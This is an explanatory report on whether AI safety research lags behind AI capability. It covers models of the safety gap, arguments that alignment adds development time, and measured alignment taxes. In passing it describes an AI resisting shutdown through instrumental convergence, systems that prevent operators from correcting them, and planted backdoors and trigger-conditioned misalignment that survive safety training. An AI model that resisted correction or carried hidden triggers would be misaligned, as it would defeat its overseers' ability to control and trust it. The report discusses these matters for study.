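# Does AI safety research lag behind AI capability, and is the gap widening?

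## What does it mean to say that safety lags behind capability?

Safety research in artificial intelligence (AI) aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It is a smaller and less visible effort than the work to make those systems more powerful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that many commentators think technical safety research is progressing substantially more slowly than AI capability. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) If these commentators are right, developers will eventually have systems that nobody knows how to run safely, and they may have some already.

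Nuclear weapons are an example of such a lag. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan within a month. The Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons went to the United Nations in June 1946, but the members never adopted it. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Scientists did not begin the Pugwash Conferences, a series of meetings on arms control, until 1957. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, judged that the meetings started "roughly 15 years too late". They started twelve years after the first test, so a lag of fifteen years has to be counted from 1942, when the bomb was still being developed. Even when the dates are known, the length of the lag depends on which event it is measured from.

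### The terms

Capability is what an AI system can do, regardless of what people use it for. For example, writing working code is the same capability whether the code schedules a hospital's appointments or breaks into its records.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers, or humanity, intend, though definitions differ over whose intentions count. For Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a system is aligned, roughly, if and only if it acts as its users or designers intend. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe alignment as behaviour that matches the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The difference matters when the user is a criminal, because a system that faithfully helps him is aligned with him but with very few other people.

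Safety research covers more than alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe, and a technical solution to alignment would by itself prevent only the one in which AI systems whose goals conflict with human values take power. A small group could still use an obedient system to dominate everyone else, or a state could start a war to stop a rival from building one. Disruptions could accumulate faster than societies recover from them, or people could gradually hand over control because their competitors were doing so. Safety research also includes testing models, for example for the ability to deceive their operators, and monitoring systems already in use.

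This report also uses two labels that are not established terms. A value-preserving technology leaves people able to live by and pursue what they value. A merely capable technology is powerful but has nothing built in to protect those things. For example, software that runs a power grid at the lowest possible cost is merely capable. A version that also will not cut off a hospital to save money, and that lets its operators overrule it, is partly value-preserving. Most real systems would fall between the two.

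### Three claims

The word "lag" covers at least three claims, and people slide between them.

The *project claim* is that a team takes longer to build a system if it insists that the system be safe than a team building an equally capable system without that requirement.

The *field claim* is that, as of a given date, developers have already built systems more capable than anyone knows how to make safe.

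The *trend claim* is that the distance between what developers have built and what they could build safely is growing.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose a safe system takes ten years to build and a careless one takes six. The project claim is true, but if every developer takes the ten years, no unsafe system exists and the field claim is false. A field can also fall behind on safety work that would have been quick, because nobody started it. The Pugwash meetings look like an example, since physicists needed no new discovery to meet and talk. If a field stays exactly one year behind for decades, the field claim is true the whole time, but the delay never grows.

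The claims also need different evidence. An argument about the nature of the work or a comparison of real projects can support the project claim. A single good measurement could settle the field claim. The trend claim is the hardest to establish because it requires measurements in the same unit from at least two dates.

### The capability frontier and the safety range

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a simple model of the field claim in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, a March 2025 essay. (In a later essay in the series, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he says that he works at the AI developer Anthropic and writes only for himself.) The model considers one developer and places all AI systems on a single line from weak to powerful. The developer's *capability frontier*, *C*, is the most powerful system it has developed or deployed so far. Its *safety range*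 extends up to *S*, the most powerful system it could develop or deploy safely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt the model and add the exact condition that deployment is safe if and only if *S* > *C*. The *safety lag* is how far *S* has fallen below *C*.

Carlsmith compares AI development to an expedition walking into a dark cave, where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, a rather weak flashlight for spotting it, and the option to stop walking. The lamp stands for safety progress, which extends the safety range. The flashlight stands for risk evaluation, the tests and forecasts that show where the frontier and the safety range are. Stopping stands for what he calls capability restraint.

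Much of what is called safety research assesses risk rather than making AI systems safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include in this category tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts of AI progress and audits that look for hidden objectives in a model, and they argue that such work loses much of its value if the developer cannot stop. A field could also double its output of tests while its safety range, meaning the range of capabilities it can develop safely, barely changed. Carlsmith concedes that the line between assessing risk and improving safety is blurry, because understanding when a system is dangerous often helps in making it safe.

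This is a toy model, and some of its simplifications affect what a "lag" can mean. The "if" half of the condition is too strong because, as Carlsmith notes, a developer able to build a system safely can still choose to build it unsafely. A range above the frontier is therefore necessary for safety but not sufficient.

"Safely" also needs a standard, and Carlsmith suggests fixing one, such as a maximum probability of failure. The range depends on that standard, so two people can agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether safety is behind. For example, a developer who accepts a one-in-ten chance of disaster has a longer range than one with the same knowledge who accepts one in a thousand.

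Each developer also has its own frontier and range, whereas the claim about the field covers all developers. Suppose that developer A has a frontier of 30 and a range of 35, and developer B has a frontier of 40 and a range of 25. Comparing the highest frontier with the longest range gives a lag of 5. But B runs the dangerous system, and its own lag is 15. If A published its methods and B used them, B's lag would fall to 5 without any new research. For the field as a whole, then, the frontier means the highest capability that any developer has reached, and the range means the highest capability that developers could handle safely with present knowledge. These definitions give the smaller lag and leave out the harm that comes from developers who ignore what others know.

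Finally, nobody knows where the range ends. Carlsmith notes that someone who thinks the problem is easy would draw the line very high, and someone who thinks AI is safe by default might not draw one at all. He adds that he doesn't intend his diagram as a claim about how the line has moved over time. The model gives the field claim and the trend claim a definite meaning, but it isn't evidence for either.

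### What "widening" could mean

Suppose capability doubles every year and safety is always one year behind. In the first year, capability is at 10 and safety is at 5.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability frontier | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Safety range | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Difference | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Ratio | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |

Whether the gap is widening depends on how it is measured. It doubles every year if measured as a difference, but stays constant if measured as a ratio or a delay. A critic can therefore publish the difference and a developer the delay without either making an arithmetical mistake.

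The difference doesn't always grow when safety stays one year behind. If capability instead rises by 10 points a year (20, 30, 40) and safety follows a year later (10, 20, 30), the difference stays at 10 while the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3, so safety is catching up as measured by the ratio. If capability doubles each year, safety would have to reach 15 in the second year and 35 in the third to hold the difference at its original 5. Safety researchers would then have to cut their delay from twelve months to a little over two by the third year, which is much harder than keeping the delay constant.

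A deeper problem is that capability has no natural unit. Two metres is twice as long as one metre on any ruler, but a system that scores 40 is not necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 20, because the scores depend on which tasks somebody chose and how they marked them. Suppose a second laboratory measures the same systems on a scale where each doubling of the original score adds one point. The frontier is then at about 3.3, 4.3 and 5.3, the range is at 2.3, 3.3 and 4.3, and the gap stays at 1 every year instead of growing.

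The delay stays the same when the scale is re-marked in this way. If today's safety range equals the frontier of a year ago, it does so on every scale that keeps the systems in the same order. That makes time the most trustworthy of the three measures, but it is ambiguous. The delay can mean how long ago the frontier was where the range is now, or how long researchers will need to extend the range to today's frontier. The two agree in the table only because growth there is perfectly regular; in general the second requires a forecast. A constant delay also hides changes of pace. If capability began doubling every six months and safety stayed one year behind, the frontier would settle at four times the range instead of twice.

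Real capability is also "extremely multi-dimensional," as Carlsmith puts it, though he says the model still works if one thinks of unsafe regions in a space of capabilities. A developer might know how to safely deploy a superb translator but have no idea how to safely deploy an agent that breaks into computer networks. The developer's safety lag would then be zero for translation and large for hacking, and any single figure for "the gap" would depend on how much weight each capability gets.

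A steady lag can still be harmful. The condition *S* > *C* depends only on which quantity is larger, so a lag that has always been one year still leaves every new system outside the safety range on the day of its release. While the systems are weak, the consequences may be a nuisance. If systems above, say, 30 can do irreparable damage, then the third year in the table is the dangerous one, even though neither the ratio nor the delay has changed. The field claim, together with rising capability, is enough to cause alarm. The trend claim matters for how much harder researchers would have to work to catch up, or how long developers would have to wait for them.

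### Where the idea comes from

Bill Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems when he wrote the essay that contains the remark about Pugwash. The essay was about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics. He argued that these differ from nuclear weapons because their products can copy themselves and small groups could misuse them without rare materials or large facilities. He thought that with nanotechnology, as with nuclear technology, it was "far easier to create destructive uses" than constructive ones.

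Joy then considered whether defences could arrive in time. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed an immune system for the planet, in which tiny machines would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy answered that such a shield might attack the living world it was meant to protect. More generally, he held that the new technologies were too powerful for anyone to shield against "in the time frame of interest". The only alternative he saw was relinquishment, a deliberate decision not to develop the most dangerous technologies, and he cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, rejected this. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) called the developments inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

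Joy thought the breakthrough to self-copying molecular assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, and it did not happen in that time. But his point about order does not depend on the timing, and would apply to any technology whose destructive form is easier to make than the defence against it.

Philosophers soon turned that point about order into a policy called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

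Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, applied the argument to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he observed that an offensive technology tends to need much less sophistication than a defence against it. Guns, for example, came centuries before bulletproof vests. He thought the decisive event for AI might be the first system to cross some threshold of intelligence, such as the ability to keep improving itself. If so, someone has to build a "Friendly" AI, one that is benevolent towards humanity, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. That makes the project claim urgent, because a careful team that needs longer would lose to a careless one that started at the same time.

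The chapter also describes a way the gap could widen. Yudkowsky imagined that nanotechnology would make enormous computers possible, which might make AI easier to build without making friendliness easier to achieve. Any such resource, once cheap, raises the frontier without extending the range. But the computers were hypothetical, and he was open about how much he relied on judgement, writing that he could not derive his expectation of sudden jumps in intelligence from a confirmed theory. He and Joy gave reasons to expect safety to lag behind capability, but neither had measurements from two dates to compare.

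### Why capability does not bring alignment with it

All of this assumes that capability can advance without safety advancing with it. Someone might object that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is right and do it. The most capable systems would then be the safest, and safety researchers would only need to wait for them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, answers with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal however intelligent it is. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Because such skill can serve any goal, a brilliant planner could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi forever.

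The thesis draws support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth about ethics and remain unmoved. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume. Even if certain moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might be superb at planning but unable to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational, but the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants, which is the ability that matters for predicting what a powerful machine will do.

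Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. "Final goal" may also not be the right description at all. Burden et al. point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously choose their behaviour to maximise any one quantity, and that it is unclear whether advanced AI systems would.

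Even a machine that only counts sand may not be harmless, because some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. His first example is self-preservation, since an agent can do more counting if it continues to exist. A capable sand-counter would therefore have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, even if it bore them no ill will.

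The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, so it doesn't imply anything about which ones developers are likely to produce. It could be true even if ordinary training yielded decent goals nearly every time. But if it is true, developers can't rely on intelligence alone to supply those goals. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent system a goal that respects human beings, even for someone who already knows how to build the intelligence. He also asserts, almost in passing, that an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but this claim about difficulty needs its own argument.

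## Why would a system that preserves human values take longer to build?

Yudkowsky made an argument of that kind in 2017 in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. It appeared on Arbital, a website that explained technical subjects and let readers vote on propositions. He was writing for people who accepted the orthogonality thesis but doubted that an aligned AGI would take much longer to build than an unaligned one. He answered them with the project claim and included a number.

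### The proposition

Yudkowsky compares a responsible team building an aligned advanced AI with a careless team building an unaligned, "unlimited" superintelligence. The responsible team hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the careless team takes every shortcut it can. Both teams have the same ideas about how to make AI capable, and similar computing power. Yudkowsky proposes that the responsible team will ordinarily need at least 50% more serial time than the careless one, or two more years, whichever is less.

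If the careless project takes *T* years, the careful one therefore needs at least *T*/2 or 2 extra years, whichever is smaller.

| Careless project | Minimum extra time | Careful project | Extra time as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 3 years | 50% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 6 years | 50% |
| 8 years | 2 years | 10 years | 25% |

If the careless project lasts more than four years, the two-year limit applies, and the minimum delay becomes a smaller percentage of the project's length, falling to 10% for a twenty-year project. For a one-year project the minimum delay is six months, which would matter a great deal if the careless team were three months behind but hardly at all if it were three years behind.

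The 25% threshold is low, since a project could have almost a 75% chance of failing and still count as careful. Most people would want far better odds from a machine that might be impossible to switch off. Better odds would presumably take longer to achieve, so the proposition describes the minimum extra time needed.

Yudkowsky also doesn't say how advanced the careful team's system has to be. He requires only that it be "advanced", while the careless team builds a superintelligence without limits.

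### Serial time and total effort

Serial time is the time taken by steps that must follow one another. Suppose making an AI safe requires 600 person-years of work that any number of people can share, plus four discoveries that take three years each and depend on the one before. Sixty researchers would finish the shared work in ten years, and six hundred would finish it in one, but the discoveries would take twelve years in either case. If a careless team needs eight years to build a dangerous system, the safety work will be ready in time only if it starts at least four years before that team does, however many researchers are hired.

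Serial time also affects which research is worth doing. Suppose a line of research completes half of the shared work but brings the dangerous system two years closer. In this example the research does harm, even though it saves many person-years of work, because it takes away two of the eight years that the discoveries need.

It is hard to know how much alignment work has to be done in sequence. Hundreds of people can study the behaviour of existing models at once. Developing a theory of how a machine comes to have goals might be harder to divide up, since somebody may have to find the right concepts before anyone else can build on them.

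Two qualifications weaken the argument a little. First, capability research has serial steps too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that limits on parallel work would slow the explosion of progress that might follow once AI systems do the research, and that strict enough limits would prevent it. The delay therefore depends on how much longer the safe project's chain of serial steps is. Second, extra work lengthens a project only if it falls on the longest chain. If five engineers build a monitoring system while their colleagues spend a year training the model, the project costs more but takes no longer.

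### The comparison with other engineering

Yudkowsky supports the 50% figure first with an outside view, which means ignoring the details of AI and looking at how similar projects have gone. He lists six demands that a customer might make of a system:

- safety of any kind
- reliable behaviour in new situations that nobody can test in advance
- reliable behaviour under strong forces
- avoidance of a single catastrophic failure
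- resistance to strong optimisation, which can push a system into unusual states
- conformity to the complicated details of what a user wants

In his experience, any one of these usually adds at least 50% to development time. An aligned AGI would have to meet most of them, and he thinks a project facing two or more would need extraordinary luck to avoid the delay.

His examples come from several fields. Engineers check a space probe with special care because they cannot repair it after launch. Rockets would be far cheaper if it didn't matter whether they exploded. NASA has written almost error-free code at a hundred times the usual cost per line, and the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, spent well over 50% more time on each feature. Cryptographers put many times more effort into a trustworthy cipher than an amateur needs to invent one he believes is secure.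 Surgeons take longer over a human patient than they would over an equally complicated operation on a large plant if killing one plant in ten were acceptable.

Yudkowsky gives no sources for these figures, but published accounts allow a rough check on two of them. In 1996 *Fast Company* reported that about 260 people, with a budget of $35 million a year, wrote and maintained the space shuttle's flight software. The program had 420,000 lines, and its last three versions had one error each. The magazine ranked the group among the most expensive software organisations in the United States per line of code. So NASA paid a large premium, though the article doesn't establish that it was a hundredfold.

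The clearest figures for secure operating systems come from seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines. Its developers reported in 2009 that they designed and wrote it in roughly 2 person-years, then spent about 20 on a mathematical proof that the code did what its specification required. Much of that work went into reusable tools, so they expected a second such system to take about 8 person-years including the proof, twice the effort of an ordinary one. That 100% increase is still well above Yudkowsky's 50%.

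But both checks measure money or effort, and the proposition is about serial time. NASA's 260 people could work in parallel, so the size of the team doesn't show how long the work took. Several of the other examples compare different products, such as rockets and airplanes, rather than the same product with and without added safety, and no one has measured how long surgeons would take to work on plants. Yudkowsky also chose the cases himself, and none is a project where the safer design was quicker to build. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue similarly that a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares relies on parables and analogies where it should have evidence.

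Yudkowsky adds that people are bad at guessing how long projects take. He recalls an experiment in which students' average-case and best-case forecasts were indistinguishable, and the actual results were slightly worse than their worst-case forecasts. In a famous example from the early days of AI, somebody assigned computer vision to undergraduates as a summer project. This tendency to underestimate is a good reason to expect alignment to take longer than optimists predict. It doesn't show that alignment adds 50%, because the careless team will underestimate its work too.

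The examples make it plausible that strong safety demands are expensive. They say much less about how many months those demands add.

### The extra work in a careful project

Part of Yudkowsky's inside-view argument is that a careful team has more to build. The team needs ways to see what the system is doing internally, and perhaps a second AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first. It also has to build whatever makes the system care about the right things, while a careless team might settle for a reward button.

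Some of the other delays would come from waiting. If every major action needs a person's approval, the system can work only as fast as people can approve its actions. Programmers would question it at length about what it expects to happen before letting it act, while colleagues slowed it down to read its internal states. Test phases would be longer. When something strange happened, a careful team would stop to find out why, while a careless team would try patches until the program ran again.

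The remaining items are shortcuts that the careful team must not take. It can let the AI improve itself only in pieces small enough to be relatively safe. It can't put an enormous neural network in any part of the system that people need to understand. It also can't rent servers from Amazon, because it shouldn't trust an outside company with the code or connect the AI so closely to the internet.

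Yudkowsky argues that anyone with a concrete plan for aligning an AI will have some list of precautions, though not necessarily this one, and that one item on it will turn out to need five times more work than expected.

Waiting is Yudkowsky's best evidence about serial time, since approval, questioning and investigation have to happen in sequence, while a second team can often do the extra construction in parallel. Avoiding the forbidden shortcuts could add the most time, but this is also the most dated part of his argument. A modern language model is an enormous neural network, and its makers can read only fragments of what happens inside it. No leading developer is on the careful path by Yudkowsky's standard, so any delay measured on today's models comes from meeting a less demanding one.

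Alternatively, the standard may have been wrong. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that the best-known worries about AI were based on the assumption that a system would pursue specified objectives or learn from sparse rewards by open-ended trial and error. Developers instead built systems that imitate vast amounts of human writing. If this is right, existing systems need a new list of precautions, which might be shorter.

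### Failures that nobody can correct

Engineers usually learn from failure. When a bridge cracks, they find the weak joint and make it stronger in the next bridge. This is efficient because the failure shows them where to look.

Suppose a system has fifty parts, and each part independently has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would be fatal in use. On average, two or three parts are flawed. If the team can survive failures, it can run the system, see what breaks, and repair those two or three parts. If the first failure is final, the team succeeds only when all fifty parts are sound, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. To raise that to Yudkowsky's 25%, the team would have to cut the chance of a flaw in each part to about 2.7%, and to reach 90%, to about 0.2%. It would have to do this for all fifty parts, because it doesn't know which ones are flawed.

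Yudkowsky makes the same point with the space shuttle. Engineers did not know in advance that the O-rings, the rubber seals in its boosters, would behave unexpectedly, so they couldn't reinforce only those. Builders without exact knowledge have to make everything stronger than necessary. He suggests that this is why some Roman bridges are still standing after two thousand years, probably longer than their design required.

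The argument depends on the failure being final, but language model failures have mostly been recoverable. Users found tricks that made ChatGPT break its rules, OpenAI trained the model against those tricks, and they became less effective. Bostrom's instrumental convergence gives a reason why this trial and error might stop working, since a sufficiently capable system could prevent its operators from correcting it. But it is unknown whether that will happen, and how much developers could learn from weaker systems first. If they can learn from a long run of survivable failures beforehand, the careful project needs much less extra time than the fifty-part example implies.

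### Can alignment pay for itself?

Researchers call the added burden of aligning a system the alignment tax. Wiktionary traces the term to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. One objection to Yudkowsky is that the tax has sometimes been negative, because the training that made language models behave better also made them more useful.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates three burdens of aligning a model. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the money, labour and computing power that alignment takes. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a raw model and having one aligned well enough to release.

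Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI, and his figures for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, are old but still instructive. OpenAI had trained the model on human feedback. People ranked its answers, and further training rewarded the kind they preferred. InstructGPT got somewhat worse at question answering and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing the original training text back in. On prompts from OpenAI's users, people preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the raw GPT-3 model with 175 billion. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a review by Canale (2026), includes a similar early result. Feedback training weakened some abilities in models below about 10 billion parameters but improved models of 13 and 52 billion.

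This is strong evidence against the idea that alignment always makes a system worse. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, for two reasons.

Even a careless company would train on human feedback, because customers want a model that answers their questions. Both of Yudkowsky's teams would do alignment work that pays for itself, so the difference between them is the work that customers don't reward, such as six more months of looking for rare failures.

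Second, a system that performs well can still take longer to build. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes between competitiveness on date, cost and performance. In its assessment, training an AI to have human values would do very well on performance but badly on date, because it is probably harder to get right than other approaches.

Leike writes that aligning GPT-3 took about nine months. OpenAI collected prompts and example answers, trained the model on the examples, collected comparisons, trained a model of people's preferences, trained GPT-3 against that model, and then evaluated the result. By the time he wrote, OpenAI could get a pretty good model in three months by reusing data and code.

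The delay fell by two thirds, from nine months to three. A nine-month delay meets Yudkowsky's 50% threshold if the raw model took eighteen months or less to build, while a three-month delay meets it only if the raw model took six months or less. But Leike warned against assuming that the delay would keep shrinking. He expected that models would at some point become too capable for the same techniques, particularly once they did work that humans struggle to evaluate, and developers would then need new methods that were not ready.

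### Alignment taxes measured in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies nearly all measure the performance tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so an improvement counts as a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses a stricter definition that sets the tax at zero whenever the score stays the same or improves, so it can never show that alignment helped.

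The largest losses appear in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of how to refuse harmful questions. They used two sets of examples: in DirectRefusal the model thinks for a fixed, short time and refuses, while in SafeChain it reasons at length first. They then measured the model's accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully.

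| Stage | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe by this measure but lowered its accuracy by 31 percentage points, leaving it less accurate than before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and only about halved the harmful answers, so the model still answered almost a third of the questions harmfully. The measure is crude, though. For example, the researchers treat a request for the "f word" in Spanish as a harmful question.

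Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. A second model, made by DeepSeek, lost only 1 point on the science test after training on SafeChain. The SafeChain examples originally came from a DeepSeek model, and the researchers suspected that familiar-looking data did less damage, although the safety gain was also small. With a third model, SafeChain reduced accuracy by 8 points and made harmful answers slightly more common.

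Later work supports their suspicion about the data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that rewrites safety examples to resemble the model's own output. Compared with plain training on DirectRefusal, the method improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% while keeping the gain in safety. The further the examples were from the model's usual output, the more reasoning ability it lost. Much of the 31-point safety tax therefore probably came from a clumsy training method rather than from safety itself.

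Even so, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier remedies for the alignment tax still left a slight loss in performance. The loss can also vary widely between tasks and models, which a single average would mostly hide. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), stronger alignment cut one model's score on school mathematics from 82.2% to 65.5%, but its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by only 2 points and its score for truthfulness rose by almost 5. Another model lost about 2 points on the same mathematics test.

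Canale describes the effort needed to hold one kind of risk at a fixed level as *aN*^*α*, where *N* is the size of the model. If *α* is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. For small text classifiers that had to resist hostile inputs, he found an exponent of 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much defensive training. For reducing risky attitudes in a family of open language models, the exponent was 0.48, or about three times the effort. For correcting false answers, the exponent was close to zero. These results are encouraging, but the growth steepened among the largest models he tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters, and he makes no claim about frontier models.

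None of this measures how long a project takes. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the DirectRefusal training that lowered the model's score by 31 points took ten minutes on eight processors. A large performance tax can therefore come with almost no delay, and a year of testing can delay a project without lowering the model's score at all.

### Is alignment a separate part of the machine?

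Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that the comparison with rockets is wrong. Swapping a fuel tank with a fin makes the rocket fail immediately, but swapping two neighbouring layers of a neural network often leaves a model that works almost as well. Doubling a model's size or training data without changing anything else usually works too, and bigger models are often more robust. If machine learning tolerates this much change, the effort needed to make rockets safe may be a poor guide to the effort needed to make AI safe.

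Pope also argues that a model learns its values much as it learns everything else, from its data and rewards, so alignment is not a component that engineers attach to a finished intelligence. He thinks new ways of making models capable tend to work well with existing ways of aligning them. If he is right, the careful team would need different training data more than a second machine.

A recent experiment at OpenAI fits this view. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, keeping total computing power the same. The model did better than an otherwise identical model trained without them on 44 of 53 alignment tests and significantly worse on only 3. When the researchers took the 5% entirely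 from conversations about health, the model also improved on 17 tests unrelated to health. Those tests cover behaviour such as deception and cheating, not mathematics or coding, so they don't settle whether there is a performance tax. But the results suggest that good behaviour can spread without a separate component for each situation.

According to *Value Alignment Tax* (2026), training a model towards one value also shifts its other values. After improving a model's honesty, a team may therefore have to recheck its fairness and caution, which adds time because these steps can't be done in parallel.

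Pope also argues that an alignment method that works 99% of the time is close to a complete solution, because nobody is adapting to defeat it during training. In computer security, a defence that stops 99% of attacks on a network soon stops almost none, because the attackers adapt. He concedes that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but says the goal is never to create one.

The difficulty is knowing that the figure is 99%. Qureshi describes an experiment in which the researcher Owain Evans trained a model on harmful seafood recipes mixed with normal ones. The model generally behaved well but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context. It could have passed a standard safety test, because the testers would have had no reason to ask about the sea.

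The history of AI supports Pope more than Yudkowsky, who argued that AI problems tend to be harder than people expect. Pope points out that many experts wrongly expected large neural networks to memorise their training data and learn nothing general. The inventor of one well-known method of generating images also had it running within a day, though Yudkowsky had assumed it could not have worked at the first attempt.

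Still, Pope mostly argues that it is easy to give a model good values, while much of the delay Yudkowsky expects comes from finding out whether the model has them. Yudkowsky says that alignment could be easy in theory and still take 50% longer in practice. Even a developer who got everything right at the first attempt would have to test the system for months before knowing it. Pope gives good reasons to expect less building work and fewer redesigns, but not to expect shorter tests of a system whose failure would be permanent.

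### Would modest goals be enough?

Another objection is that a safe system might only need to do limited tasks, leave the rest of the world alone and stop when told. That sounds much easier than writing down everything people care about.

Yudkowsky has already allowed for systems with modest goals. His inside view discusses a "Task AGI", a system that carries out limited jobs, and most of the precautions on his list apply to it. Modest goals shorten the specification but may not shorten the testing, because developers still have to make sure that the limits hold in every part of the system and that each new improvement stays within them.

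They do show that the proposition is unclear about what "advanced" means, because a system with limited goals could also have limited abilities. People who disagree about the 50% may therefore have different systems in mind. If "advanced" means good enough to do useful scientific work, the careful team might finish before the careless team reaches unlimited superintelligence, which would make the proposition false. If it means powerful enough to protect the world from that superintelligence, the careful team has a much harder job.

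### What language models have tested

Current models support the premise that capability can grow while safety gets worse. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, learning to reason raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%, 50.7% and 29.5% in three models. Reducing it then took separate work. But giving a harmful answer is not the same as having a dangerous goal, and all three models came from the same original.

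Canale's experiments also support the premise that hidden faults are harder to remove than known ones. He planted a backdoor in models of five sizes, so that a secret trigger made them misbehave. Training that used knowledge of the trigger removed the fault with between 128 and 256 examples, but the fault survived general safety training without that knowledge in four of the five sizes.

The 50% figure remains untested. A fair test would need two teams with the same ideas and computers, one careful and one careless, and a record of how long each took to reach the same capability. Benchmark scores before and after ten minutes of training can't replace that record. Research on language models also hasn't settled whether feedback will keep working on tasks that people cannot judge, or whether developers will ever face a failure that they get no chance to correct. Yudkowsky's argument depends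 mostly on those two premises, and testing the second directly would mean risking such a failure.

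## Do people choose what is more fun than survival?

Even if a safe AI took no longer to build than a careless one, people might put off building it because something else appealed to them more. On this view, people pursue what is more fun than survival, so the technologies that would keep them alive arrive late.

The idea that people choose fun over survival could apply to users or to researchers. Users might pay for technologies that please them and neglect those that sustain them, so companies would build what pleases. Researchers might choose to make AI more capable because that work is absorbing, prestigious and well paid. Either claim could be true without the other, since cautious users could still depend on engineers who choose their work because they enjoy it.

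### False signs of success

In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006) gave the version about users a biological basis. Animals cannot perceive their own reproductive success. They desire things that used to accompany it, such as sweet food and attractive partners, because ancestors with those desires left more descendants. Technology can therefore satisfy a desire without providing the benefit that used to come with it. For example, soda is as sweet as fruit juice but has no nutrition, and watching the sitcom *Friends* takes much less effort than maintaining friendships.

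Miller grants that technology is fairly good at improving people's real chances of surviving and reproducing, but he thinks it is even better at faking them. He also thinks the fakes improve much faster than people's psychological resistance to them. If so, each generation meets pleasures stronger than the ones its parents learned to resist. He calls this the Great Temptation and suspects that every intelligent species goes through it.

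His evidence is thin. He notes that in 2005 the companies receiving the most patents included IBM, Canon and Sony but not Boeing or Toyota, and infers that most inventions now concern virtual entertainment. But IBM, Intel and Micron, all on his list, make components that hospitals and aircraft designers also use. He also mentions MIT graduates who apply to design computer games rather than rockets, but doesn't say how many.

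### Births, screens and spending

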